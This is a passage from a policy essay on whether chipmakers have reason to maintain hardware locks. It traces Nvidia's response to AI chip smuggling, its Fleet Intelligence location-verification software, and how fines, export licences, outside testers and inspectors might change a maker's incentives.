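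A large stake is a better guide to what happens after a lock is first broken. In most of these eight cases, the maker got at least part of the lock working again. Where makers had little or nothing to lose, someone else made the repairs or nobody did, except that Nvidia made one in 2021 and DJI made some before it changed its mind. Part of this difference is technical. DirecTV could reach every card by satellite and Microsoft could ban consoles from its network, but a company that sold DVD players in 2000 had no connection to them. A maker with a lot to lose is more likely to build such a connection, so even this pattern reflects both the maker's effort and the product's design.

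### If physical access decides everything

An engineer could reasonably argue that these incentives matter little, because the owner has the device at home and unlimited time, and someone with enough skill will eventually find a mistake in the design. *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists 13 consoles, phones and other devices, 11 of which hackers opened within about a year of release. It finds a "pretty clear" link between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted before it was hacked. Its main exception is the GameCube, which was poorly protected but lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

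Sony's signing error is the best example for this view. Sony had a great deal to protect and had built in an isolated processor for its secrets, but one reused number exposed its signing key, and no later spending could make the key secret again. Design also limits what effort can do afterwards, since engineers can patch only the code that the designers left open to change. On this view, the eight locks at the top of the table fell because they had flaws, and makers recovered where the design let them.

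The comparisons support the engineer's view of how soon a lock is first broken, but not of how many people get past it. Pirates defeated DirecTV's cards within a few years, and shops were selling unlockable DVD players about as quickly. But DirecTV probably had only one to three pirates for every 100 subscribers, while in most countries outside the United States owners had unlocked, or could unlock, more than half of DVD players. A pirate card cost several hundred dollars and a DVD player needed only a code from the remote control, so the engineer can argue that this explains the gap. However, pirate cards were a bad buy partly because DirecTV kept destroying them.

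The maker also pays for the design, so good design and the maker's stake are not as separate as explanations as the engineer supposes. Microsoft assigned people to the Xbox One's security two years before launch because piracy would have been so costly. Nvidia left its encoding limit where hobbyists could remove it, although it knew how to build a stronger lock. Some weak designs are honest mistakes, like Sony's, and some are inherited from a supplier, like the Switch's startup code. Others are weak because the maker decided the lock was not worth more money.

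A government-imposed lock can separate the maker's effort from good design, because the government can demand a strong design from a maker that doesn't want to maintain it. But none of the 18 locks had that combination and also faced serious attack. The region check on DVD players was weak from the start, and few people attacked the banknote and navigation locks. The last row of the invented table, which combines the best design, keen attackers and no upkeep, therefore matches none of the real locks, and its figure of three years is only a guess.

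## What restrictions cost and save an AI chipmaker

A government that restricts AI chips may end up with a strong design, keen attackers and a maker with little reason to keep up the defense, a combination that none of those 18 locks had. Nvidia is the company most likely to be in that position. The American government wants to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but smugglers are already taking them there. Many lawmakers want Nvidia to add location verification, meaning any way of checking that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. They want to catch diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Nvidia went from denying that diversion happened to announcing that some customers would have to verify where their chips were. How much this change cost Nvidia depends on where its sales now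 come from.

### Chinese sales before and after the controls

Before the US government tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia put China and the other affected countries at 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In the year to January 2025, China brought in $17 billion across all products, or 13% of Nvidia's total, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). By then, Nvidia's main AI chip for China was the H20, which it had slowed down so it could legally be sold there.

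In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. The government later agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and then to allow sales of the H200, a faster chip, for 25%. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast, although it thought $2 billion to $5 billion worth might ship if politics allowed.

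Export licences did not restore Nvidia's data-centre sales in China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government licensed almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. But finanzen.at's *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Beijing blocked imports of the H200 to strengthen China's own chip industry. By August 2026 Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China was near zero, according to The Standard. In November Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026).

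Nvidia currently has almost no legal sales in China to lose from a location check. The sales at risk are in third countries, where some buyers intend to pass the chips on and others are honest but do not want an American company to know where their machines are.

Southeast Asia matters most, because Chinese AI companies rent computing power from cloud firms there. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much those firms buy. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprint from the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year. That far overstates sales to the region, because Nvidia also books some of its revenue from Taiwan and China in Singapore. But Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, even 4% from Southeast Asian cloud firms would come to about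 $17 billion a year, as much as the whole of China brought in during the year to January 2025.

Nvidia said in July 2026 that proposed limits on shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business". On 16 November the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to *US-Chip-Exportregel* (2026), a German article based on press reports. CNA reported that Nvidia then told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping to the four Asian countries, and that nobody knew whether the halt was temporary. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

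The licence rule caused these losses. A location check would not have caused them, because Aolani's chips could have stayed where they were supposed to be while ByteDance used them over the internet.

### The account for a location check

Suppose Nvidia has built a location check for its chips, and smugglers find a way to defeat it. The estimates below are in billions of dollars a year.

Smuggling costs Nvidia almost no revenue, because somebody has already paid for every smuggled chip. When Nvidia was selling H20s in China, a smuggled H100 might have replaced a legal sale, but there are now hardly any legal sales to replace.

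The profit on sales that the failure allows is larger. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At that pace the trade would be worth $4 billion a year. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so its profit would be about $3 billion a year if every smuggled chip were an extra sale. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a smuggler's purchase only replaces someone else's, as miners' purchases did when gaming cards were sold out in 2021.

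Fines are a smaller concern for an AI chipmaker than they look from the legal maximum. American export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of disk drives to Huawei without a licence. But Seagate made those sales itself, whereas prosecutors in the AI chip cases have mostly pursued people further down the supply chain. Fortune (2026) reported the arrest of Wally Liaw, a cofounder of the server company Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty. According to KIOS, the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas but does not regard it as a target. The maximum fine on $2.5 billion would be $5 billion. If Nvidia had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of paying that each year, the expected cost would be $0.1 billion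 a year.

| Nvidia's account, in billions of dollars a year | Chips are plentiful | Nvidia can sell every chip it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Own revenue lost | 0 | 0 |
| Expected penalties | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Profit on diverted sales | 3 | 0 |
| Stake, before Washington reacts | −2.9 | 0.1 |

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The table suggests that this is true only if Nvidia had chips to spare, and for most of this period it had more orders than it could fill. The table leaves out the possibility that extra demand from smugglers helped Nvidia charge everyone more. The amount at stake in either column is tiny compared with the $64 billion in adjusted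 operating income that Nvidia reported for a single quarter of 2026.

The remaining line, damage to trust, depends on how Washington responds. Suppose that Southeast Asia is worth $17 billion a year in sales, or about $12.8 billion in profit, and that a smuggling scandal could lead the government to close that market. When chips are plentiful, the scandal has to raise the chance of closure by about 23 percentage points before a failed check leaves Nvidia worse off overall. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the region's share elsewhere and loses little from the closure. On these figures, profit alone would not have given Nvidia a reason to spend much on a location check before the autumn of 2026.

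The export rules also gave the company a reason not to track its chips. Until November 2026, a data centre in Singapore could buy advanced chips without an American licence. A company that sold to it broke the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the chips were going somewhere forbidden. A location check would give the company that knowledge. The Commerce Department tells exporters not to blind themselves to warning signs, but it is hard to convict a company of ignoring warnings from a tracking system it never installed.

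### Megaspeed and the price of a scandal

Intense scrutiny of Nvidia's exports began in November 2026, when reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, led Jensen Huang (no relation) to resign for 11 days.

American officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Neither claim is proven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Huang helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies, a figure it described as unconfirmed. If the figure is right, Nvidia's profit on those chips would be around $5.6 billion, so the amounts in the table may be too low.

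Megaspeed is also the best evidence that Nvidia did some enforcement of its own. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, where servers often sat in their boxes for weeks or months, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang testified that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not sell to.

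*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave up Megaspeed as a customer in June 2025. Megaspeed had spent billions of dollars, and nobody had ordered Nvidia to drop it. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026, 17 months later. But American authorities had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 at the latest. Lawmakers also said that Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia's two most senior witnesses disagreed about who was responsible.

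The scandal changed the account mainly through the share price and the new rules. Investors valued Nvidia at about $3.8 trillion on 17 November, so a 1% fall would cost shareholders $38 billion, more than 12 times the table's estimate of a year's profit on smuggled chips. The shares fell by as much as 13% during trading on 20 November, but that fall does not measure what smuggling cost, because it followed a report that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, and AMD's shares dropped by about the same amount. Investors also worried about who would run the company and whether spending on AI would last. Even if smuggling explains only a small part of the losses, that part could exceed every other line in the account.

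The government's trust in companies such as Nvidia fell too. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, asked whether they could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

### The chipmakers' objections

Nvidia and its trade association have argued against on-chip controls since 2025, and some of their arguments are better than others.

**Foreign buyers will stop trusting the chips.** In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Days later, a senior American official said the government was exploring better location tracking in chips, which probably didn't help Nvidia's case in Beijing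 (*US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

Critics reply that a location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. According to Transformer, it gives only a rough location and does not access the customer's data. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that security specialists think Nvidia can build one without weakening the chip. This answers the technical worry but not the political one, since Beijing complained about a chip that Nvidia says had no tracking hardware. A buyer in Malaysia may dislike even a harmless check, but it now needs an American licence, so it has a reason to tolerate one.

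One objection to hardware controls is that any control is a security hole. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*), because attackers will eventually find any way in that the maker leaves for itself or for a government. This objection is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a check that is public, only reads information and cannot change what the chip does. PC Gamer pointed out that a similar method could locate almost any hardware that talks to an outside server.

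Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in 2025 that losing the Chinese market, which she expected to grow to nearly $50 billion, would "benefit our foreign competitors in China and worldwide". Critics answer that Huawei, the strongest Chinese rival, was still far behind in the quality and number of its chips. CNA reported in November 2026 that China's leading AI labs still relied heavily on Nvidia's processors to develop their main models.

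Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States has already lost the Chinese market because Beijing no longer trusts American export policy. Even if he is right, his argument is about sales bans, and a location check doesn't ban sales. Kress's $50 billion is therefore a cost of the export rules. In third countries, a check would lose Nvidia the honest buyers who would choose a slower Chinese chip to avoid it. Nvidia hasn't published an estimate of how many there are.

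**Nvidia's supply chain is too long to watch.** Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia sells chips to server makers, who sell to distributors and cloud firms, who may resell them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

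Critics see a long chain of owners as the reason to put the check in the chip, where it would work no matter how many companies had owned it. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that the Commerce Department's export office has "no idea" which chips to investigate once they have left the country. A check would show which chips are probably where they should be and which are worth a visit. Huang still has a point about the boxes at Megaspeed, because the check cannot work on a chip that nobody has switched on.

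In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that a bill's tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible." In an earlier letter, the industry had called the requirements too costly and asked for a full technical review first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia had called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on its H100 chips. It also objected that the industry wanted proof at a global scale before it would accept the deployment that could provide it.

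Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately called chip tracking feasible, according to Infobae. The outlet reported that Nvidia did not comment and that Foster had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily. It also reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that a signal from the chip would be cheaper than inspections or sworn declarations.

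The cost does appear to be small. IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia takes in the higher figure in about 14 minutes. IAPS favours the idea, and its estimates leave out support staff, disputes with customers and repairs to the check after someone defeats it. Even at 20 times the price, money would not be the obstacle. The association may have meant that its members could not do this reliably for millions of chips at short notice, which is a more reasonable claim than the one it made.

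### From denial to a requirement

Nvidia reacted quickly to export rules when a new design would let it keep selling. The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It followed this with the H800, a similar version of the H100, and both were legal to sell. A year after the first controls, the US government changed the rules to stop sales of chips designed to fall just under the limits, and Nvidia then produced the H20.

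In a sense, these chips are restricted products that Nvidia built at a government's request, and nobody reported that it delayed. Restricting them earned Nvidia billions of dollars, because it could not have sold them otherwise. As with Netscape's export browser, anyone could check compliance by testing the product, and the company had no further duty after shipping it. Location verification differs in both respects, and Nvidia moved much more slowly on it.

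| Date | What Nvidia or its association did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion | Lawmakers were drafting a bill on location checks |
| June 2025 | Stopped selling to Megaspeed | Megaspeed had blocked inspections |
| December 2025 | Announced optional monitoring software | Prosecutors had charged smugglers over $160 million of chips |
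| March 2026 | The association called tracking "potentially infeasible" | Prosecutors announced the Supermicro arrest |
| May 2026 | Released the software, still optional | The government was licensing H200 sales to China |
| July 2026 | Reportedly cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half | Washington was proposing limits on Southeast Asia |
| October 2026 | Called the known diversion insignificant | Prosecutors charged a man over servers worth more than $300 million |
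| 30 November 2026 | Said it would require the software for some foreign cloud firms | Huang was due before Congress the next day |

Huang's denial in May 2025 was hard to believe even then. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported it when the bill appeared. Nvidia was also claiming that it could not track its products after sale. Traders in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed within about a month of the denial. When Warren challenged his earlier statements in December 2026, Huang said, "It was not a lie," and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

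The July 2026 list is a more substantial step, if the report is accurate. According to finanzen.at, the Financial Times wrote that Nvidia tightened its checks on buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan under pressure from Washington, and that excluded companies could reapply. This came four months before the scandal. But in September C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, still found routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reached China, through universities as well as through Southeast Asia.

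### What Fleet Intelligence checks

Nvidia calls the monitoring software Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds Nvidia chips. The agent sends readings, including the chips' temperature, power use, errors and software versions, to an Nvidia cloud service, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia offers the software free and presents it mainly as a way to keep expensive machines running. The agent cannot change anything on the machine, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can see what it collects.

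Attestation is the part that matters for smuggling. Nvidia's service compares each chip's signed measurements of its firmware and settings with expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or when the customer asks. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is.

The agent needs an additional method to locate a chip. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it called it optional and said that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Reuters reported at about the same time that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than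 light allows. If the round trip takes 10 thousandths of a second, the chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in southern Malaysia, that rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

Nvidia told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would use the tool against smuggling. Nvidia's May 2026 technical description of the tool explains attestation in detail but refers to location only as groups of machines that the customer has registered at the same site. A customer's own registration would be much weaker evidence of location than a timed reply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said how it would verify location during audits or when the requirement for foreign neoclouds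 would start.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre chips, but it performs attestation only on the newer two.

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | A100, A800 | No | No |
| Hopper (2022) | H100, H200, H800, H20 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (2024) | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Many of the known smuggling cases involve Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Without attestation, a dishonest customer could try to claim that it still has an H100 when it does not. This gap may close, since researchers have demonstrated a location check on the H100.

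The new requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, unlike giants such as Amazon. The requirement does not cover universities, and a shell company that plans to disappear is unlikely to install the agent. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Assuming each data-centre chip brought in $40,000, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them in the quarter to October 2026, so the tool's coverage is equivalent to less than 4% of that quarter's sales.

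A customer can also remove the agent, in which case the chip keeps working but Nvidia loses contact with it. The lost contact could be useful if somebody followed it up with one of the site visits that Nvidia has promised. Nvidia's method is closer to a console maker's ban than to a lock, except that Nvidia has not said what customers would lose.

### Google tracks its own chips

Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips, and others, across its data centres for security purposes. No law required the tracking. Google did not comment.

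Google designs AI chips mainly to use or rent out in its own data centres. If one goes missing, Google loses an expensive machine and perhaps some of its customers' data. It can also track chips it owns without putting off buyers. Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that goes missing, and its customers might object to tracking. The two companies have comparable engineering skill, but Google, which had more to lose from missing chips, was tracking them before anybody asked.

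Google's task is much easier, which weakens the comparison. Google controls the buildings, the network and the staff, and none of the staff are trying to hide a chip from it. The case shows that a large company can track its chips when everyone cooperates, but it gives little evidence of how well the same method would work on a smuggler's machine in Shenzhen.

### Why Nvidia moved in November 2026

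By 30 November Nvidia clearly had more reason to act. It faced a criminal investigation of a former customer, a new licence rule in an important market and several bills, including one that would make location checks compulsory. Its chief executive was due to answer questions from the House the next day. According to The Standard, the new requirement could ease some of the lawmakers' concerns. Nvidia also said it would create the post of chief compliance officer and have its chief security officer report directly to the chief executive.

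But Nvidia also had fewer sales to lose by acting, which may matter just as much. In May 2025 a location check might have driven away Southeast Asian buyers who faced no other restriction. By late November 2026 Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping to four Southeast Asian countries, so a check could lose it few sales there. The Commerce Department gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain a licence by showing that they had no forbidden users. A provider that can prove where its chips are may find it easier to get that licence, although it must also show who uses them. The software might therefore help Nvidia sell again to buyers it might once have put off. That resembles the A800, which Nvidia built quickly because the restriction made a sale possible.

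There are other explanations. The software was not generally available until May 2026, so Nvidia could not have required it much earlier, though that doesn't explain the six months that followed. The board created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, while Huang was out of office, so directors who had long wanted a change may have helped bring it about. Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" his company's place in geopolitics. He may be sincere, and managers do sometimes misjudge what they have at stake. Nvidia could also have been working towards the requirement for months and brought the announcement forward. The cut in approved Asian buyers in July is some evidence for this.

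The announcement cost little and set no date, so a company that only wanted to get through the hearings would have made much the same one. On 3 December Huang told the Senate committee that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". According to Mollman, he also conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," a year and a half after telling reporters that there was no evidence of smuggling. He is right that Nvidia can't stop it alone, but saying so also helps the company, which may have to explain more smuggling later.

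Nvidia's next steps will be better evidence of its willingness to defend hardware locks than its testimony. Adding attestation for Hopper chips would be one sign, because Nvidia would be spending money on chips it has already sold and can earn little more from. The strongest sign would be a refusal to supply a large cloud firm that would not install the agent, at a time when Nvidia had chips to spare and Congress was not asking about it.

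## Making it worth a chipmaker's while to defend a restriction

Nvidia announced its location requirement under congressional scrutiny, and its interest may fade when that scrutiny ends. A government that wants the work to continue has to make sure the maker loses something if the restriction fails, for as long as the chips are in use. It can fine the maker, reward it with permission to sell, give part of the job to someone else, or hold every competitor to the same rule. Governments and industries have tried all of these on other products, with mixed results.

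### Fines

In the invented example, the maker that added a lock for a government had a stake of −$50 million, because it earned $75 million on sales that the failure allowed and expected to lose only $25 million. To give it as much reason to spend on defending the lock as the maker with a stake of $100 million, the government has to add $150 million in expected penalties. The fine must be much larger than that, because the maker pays only if somebody catches the failure and proves who was responsible.

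| Chance that the maker pays | Fine needed to add $150 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $300 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1,500 million |
| 1 in 50 | $7,500 million |

With the extra penalty, the maker's best choice in the spending model is to spend about $6 million, which leaves a 7% chance that the lock fails. Without the extra penalty, the maker spends nothing. But at one in ten, the fine is 20 times what the maker earned from the failure, and few laws allow a fine that large.

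The maximum civil fine is twice the sale's value, or $8 billion a year on $4 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia's profit on those chips would be about $3 billion when it has chips to spare. The expected fine would exceed that profit only if Nvidia had more than a 37.5% chance of paying the maximum. Prosecutors have mostly pursued resellers, so the real chance is probably far lower.

Recent export fines have been large compared with the sales involved. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, settled in February 2026 over shipments through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

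| Company | Settled | Illegal sales | Paid | Paid per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | $0.27 |
| Cadence | 2025 | About $45 million | Over $140 million | About $3 |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | About $126 million | About $252 million | $2 |

Cadence's illegal sales began in 2015, and it paid a decade later. Applied Materials paid the maximum civil penalty, which Nvidia's data-centre business brings in about every five hours. Like Seagate, both companies sold the goods themselves, so neither case closely resembles smuggling through a reseller. In a smuggling case, the government would have to show what Nvidia knew or should have known.

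Commerce has made that easier to show for some sales. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that rents more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100 chips to companies with Chinese parents. The exporter must find out how the data centre vets its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the government will presume that the exporter knew, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. A chipmaker can therefore be fined for ignorance that used to protect it.

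Large fines also punish a company for admitting that its lock has failed. Suppose a maker finds a failure on its own. If it reports the failure, it pays $1,500 million. If it hides the failure, it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the same sum, an average cost of $150 million, so it hides the failure. Commerce can halve the fine for companies that come forward, but $750 million is still five times the expected cost of hiding. Reporting is less expensive only if the fine for an honest report is less than a tenth of the fine for concealment, which here means less than $150 million.

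The chance of a fine also depends on who is in office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring Huang back as chief executive. A company with that kind of support may reasonably expect leniency, whatever the legal maximum is. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised investigations, but Congress cannot impose an export fine.

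Outsiders can sometimes see signs that fines are failing. Companies stop reporting their own mistakes, and settlements concern late forms and missing records instead of diverted goods.

### Permission to sell

A government can also let a maker sell more chips, or sell to more countries, as long as the lock on its chips works. Suppose a maker earns $200 million in profit from a market that the government would have a 75% chance of closing if the lock failed. A failure would then cost the maker an expected $150 million, the same as a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion fine. The government can close the market without proving anyone guilty, by refusing to renew a licence.

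James Petrie's 2024 paper on offline licensing proposes a bargain of this kind. Firmware would stop an AI chip from working unless the chip held an unused licence from a regulator. In return, makers might be able to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Petrie thought that chips with signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions and a small secure memory might support the licensing firmware within a year, and that the H100 appeared to have all three. Because the licences run out, a regulator could stop issuing them when it learned of an unrepaired flaw. The maker's customers would then have expensive machines that didn't work, which would give the maker a reason to repair a chip it had sold years before.

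Petrie also proposed a bug bounty to give people who find flaws a reason to report them. If a flaw lets smugglers move 1,000 more chips, and each sells in China for a hypothetical $10,000 more than elsewhere, the flaw is worth $10 million to them. By comparison, Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, while Microsoft's Xbox programme stops at $20,000 and doesn't cover the console's lock. Neither amount would tempt smugglers, but either may persuade a researcher to report a flaw before smugglers reach them. A maker that runs the programme and would rather not hear about flaws can set the bounties low, so a government would do better to fund the programme from a fee on exports.

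The best precedent for rewarding a chipmaker is Nvidia, which redesigned its chips within about a month in 2022 when that let it keep selling to China. Later permission was worth much less because Beijing was blocking imports, and a maker will not work hard to keep a licence that brings no sales. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that none had shipped.

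Chipmakers also bargain over licence conditions. Nvidia pressed the government to loosen the terms of its H200 licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor. The draft terms required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. Another draft condition required sellers to know who cloud companies' customers were before shipping, which Nvidia's general counsel reportedly called a deal-killer. The Commerce Department said such discussions are routine and that four departments approve the final terms.

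A government that shares in the sales may also become reluctant to stop them. Washington allowed H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue. If all 880,000 approved chips had sold at an assumed $30,000 each, its share would have been about $6.6 billion. An official who suspended the licences after a smuggling report would have given up that income.

Rewards can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the maker's conduct. The November rule abolished Commerce's programme for approving trusted data centres in advance, along with two licence exceptions for AI chips. A maker that had invested in security to qualify for them would have lost the benefit and would trust the next promise less. The clearest sign that a reward isn't working is that the government renews a licence on the same terms after a public failure.

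### Giving the job to someone else

A government can also rely less on the maker by giving part of the work of defending the lock to people who are harmed when it fails, or who at least don't profit from the failure.

Film studios, electronics makers and software companies founded AACS LA, which licenses the copy protection on Blu-ray discs. Each licensed player holds secret keys, and AACS LA can prepare new discs so that particular keys no longer open them. In early 2007 hackers extracted keys from PC playback programs. In April AACS LA announced that it had cancelled those keys, and the programs' makers issued updates with new ones. Customers who ignored the update could not play new discs, so the makers had an immediate reason to repair their products. But hackers obtained a replacement key from a preview copy of the Matrix films about a week before the first discs that rejected the old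 keys reached the shops.

AACS LA acted faster than the DVD's licensing body did, partly because it could cancel one program's keys without disabling every machine a company had sold. It could also stop that program from playing new discs. An AI chip that has reached Shenzhen can keep running on the software it already has, so cancelling its keys would hurt its new owner only if the chip needed something from outside, such as one of Petrie's licences.

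#### Outside servers and testers

Nvidia runs the servers that time its chips' replies, according to TRT World. So it would be the first, and perhaps the only one, to learn that a chip had stopped answering. An independent organisation could run the servers instead, since they are cheap. It would know how many chips had stopped answering and would have no sales to protect. But it couldn't repair a broken check, because only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips.

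Outsiders have already found things that makers did not disclose. The West Virginia University study that exposed Volkswagen cost less than $100,000. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia sold Megaspeed roughly 50,000 more chips than it told the US government about. Malaysian trade records showed Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 Nvidia processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it cut the company off. The chips may have come through other sellers, but Nvidia's own account of its sales would not have revealed them.

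Whoever pays an outside tester can influence what it finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common pool and measured some of the chimneys again. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. If chipmakers choose and pay the firms that test their location checks, the results would probably be biased in the chipmakers' favor, as the ordinary audits were in the factories' favor.

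A mandate would bring customers to companies that sell verification, such as Lucid Computing, which sells location checks for AI chips. Lucid's assurances that the technology is ready deserve as much caution as a chipmaker's claim that it isn't. A mandate might also help Nvidia if Commerce accepted the company's existing monitoring software, since AMD would have to build or buy an equivalent.

#### Government inspectors

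Unlike a server, an inspector can open the boxes, but governments rarely employ enough inspectors. In 2023 the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Random sampling makes the job more manageable. If 5% of the servers at a large site are missing, an inspector who picks 59 from the inventory at random has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

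Sampling works only if the inspector chooses which servers to see and the owner has little time to prepare. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Under the stricter agreements that many countries have signed, the International Atomic Energy Agency can demand access at 24 hours' notice.

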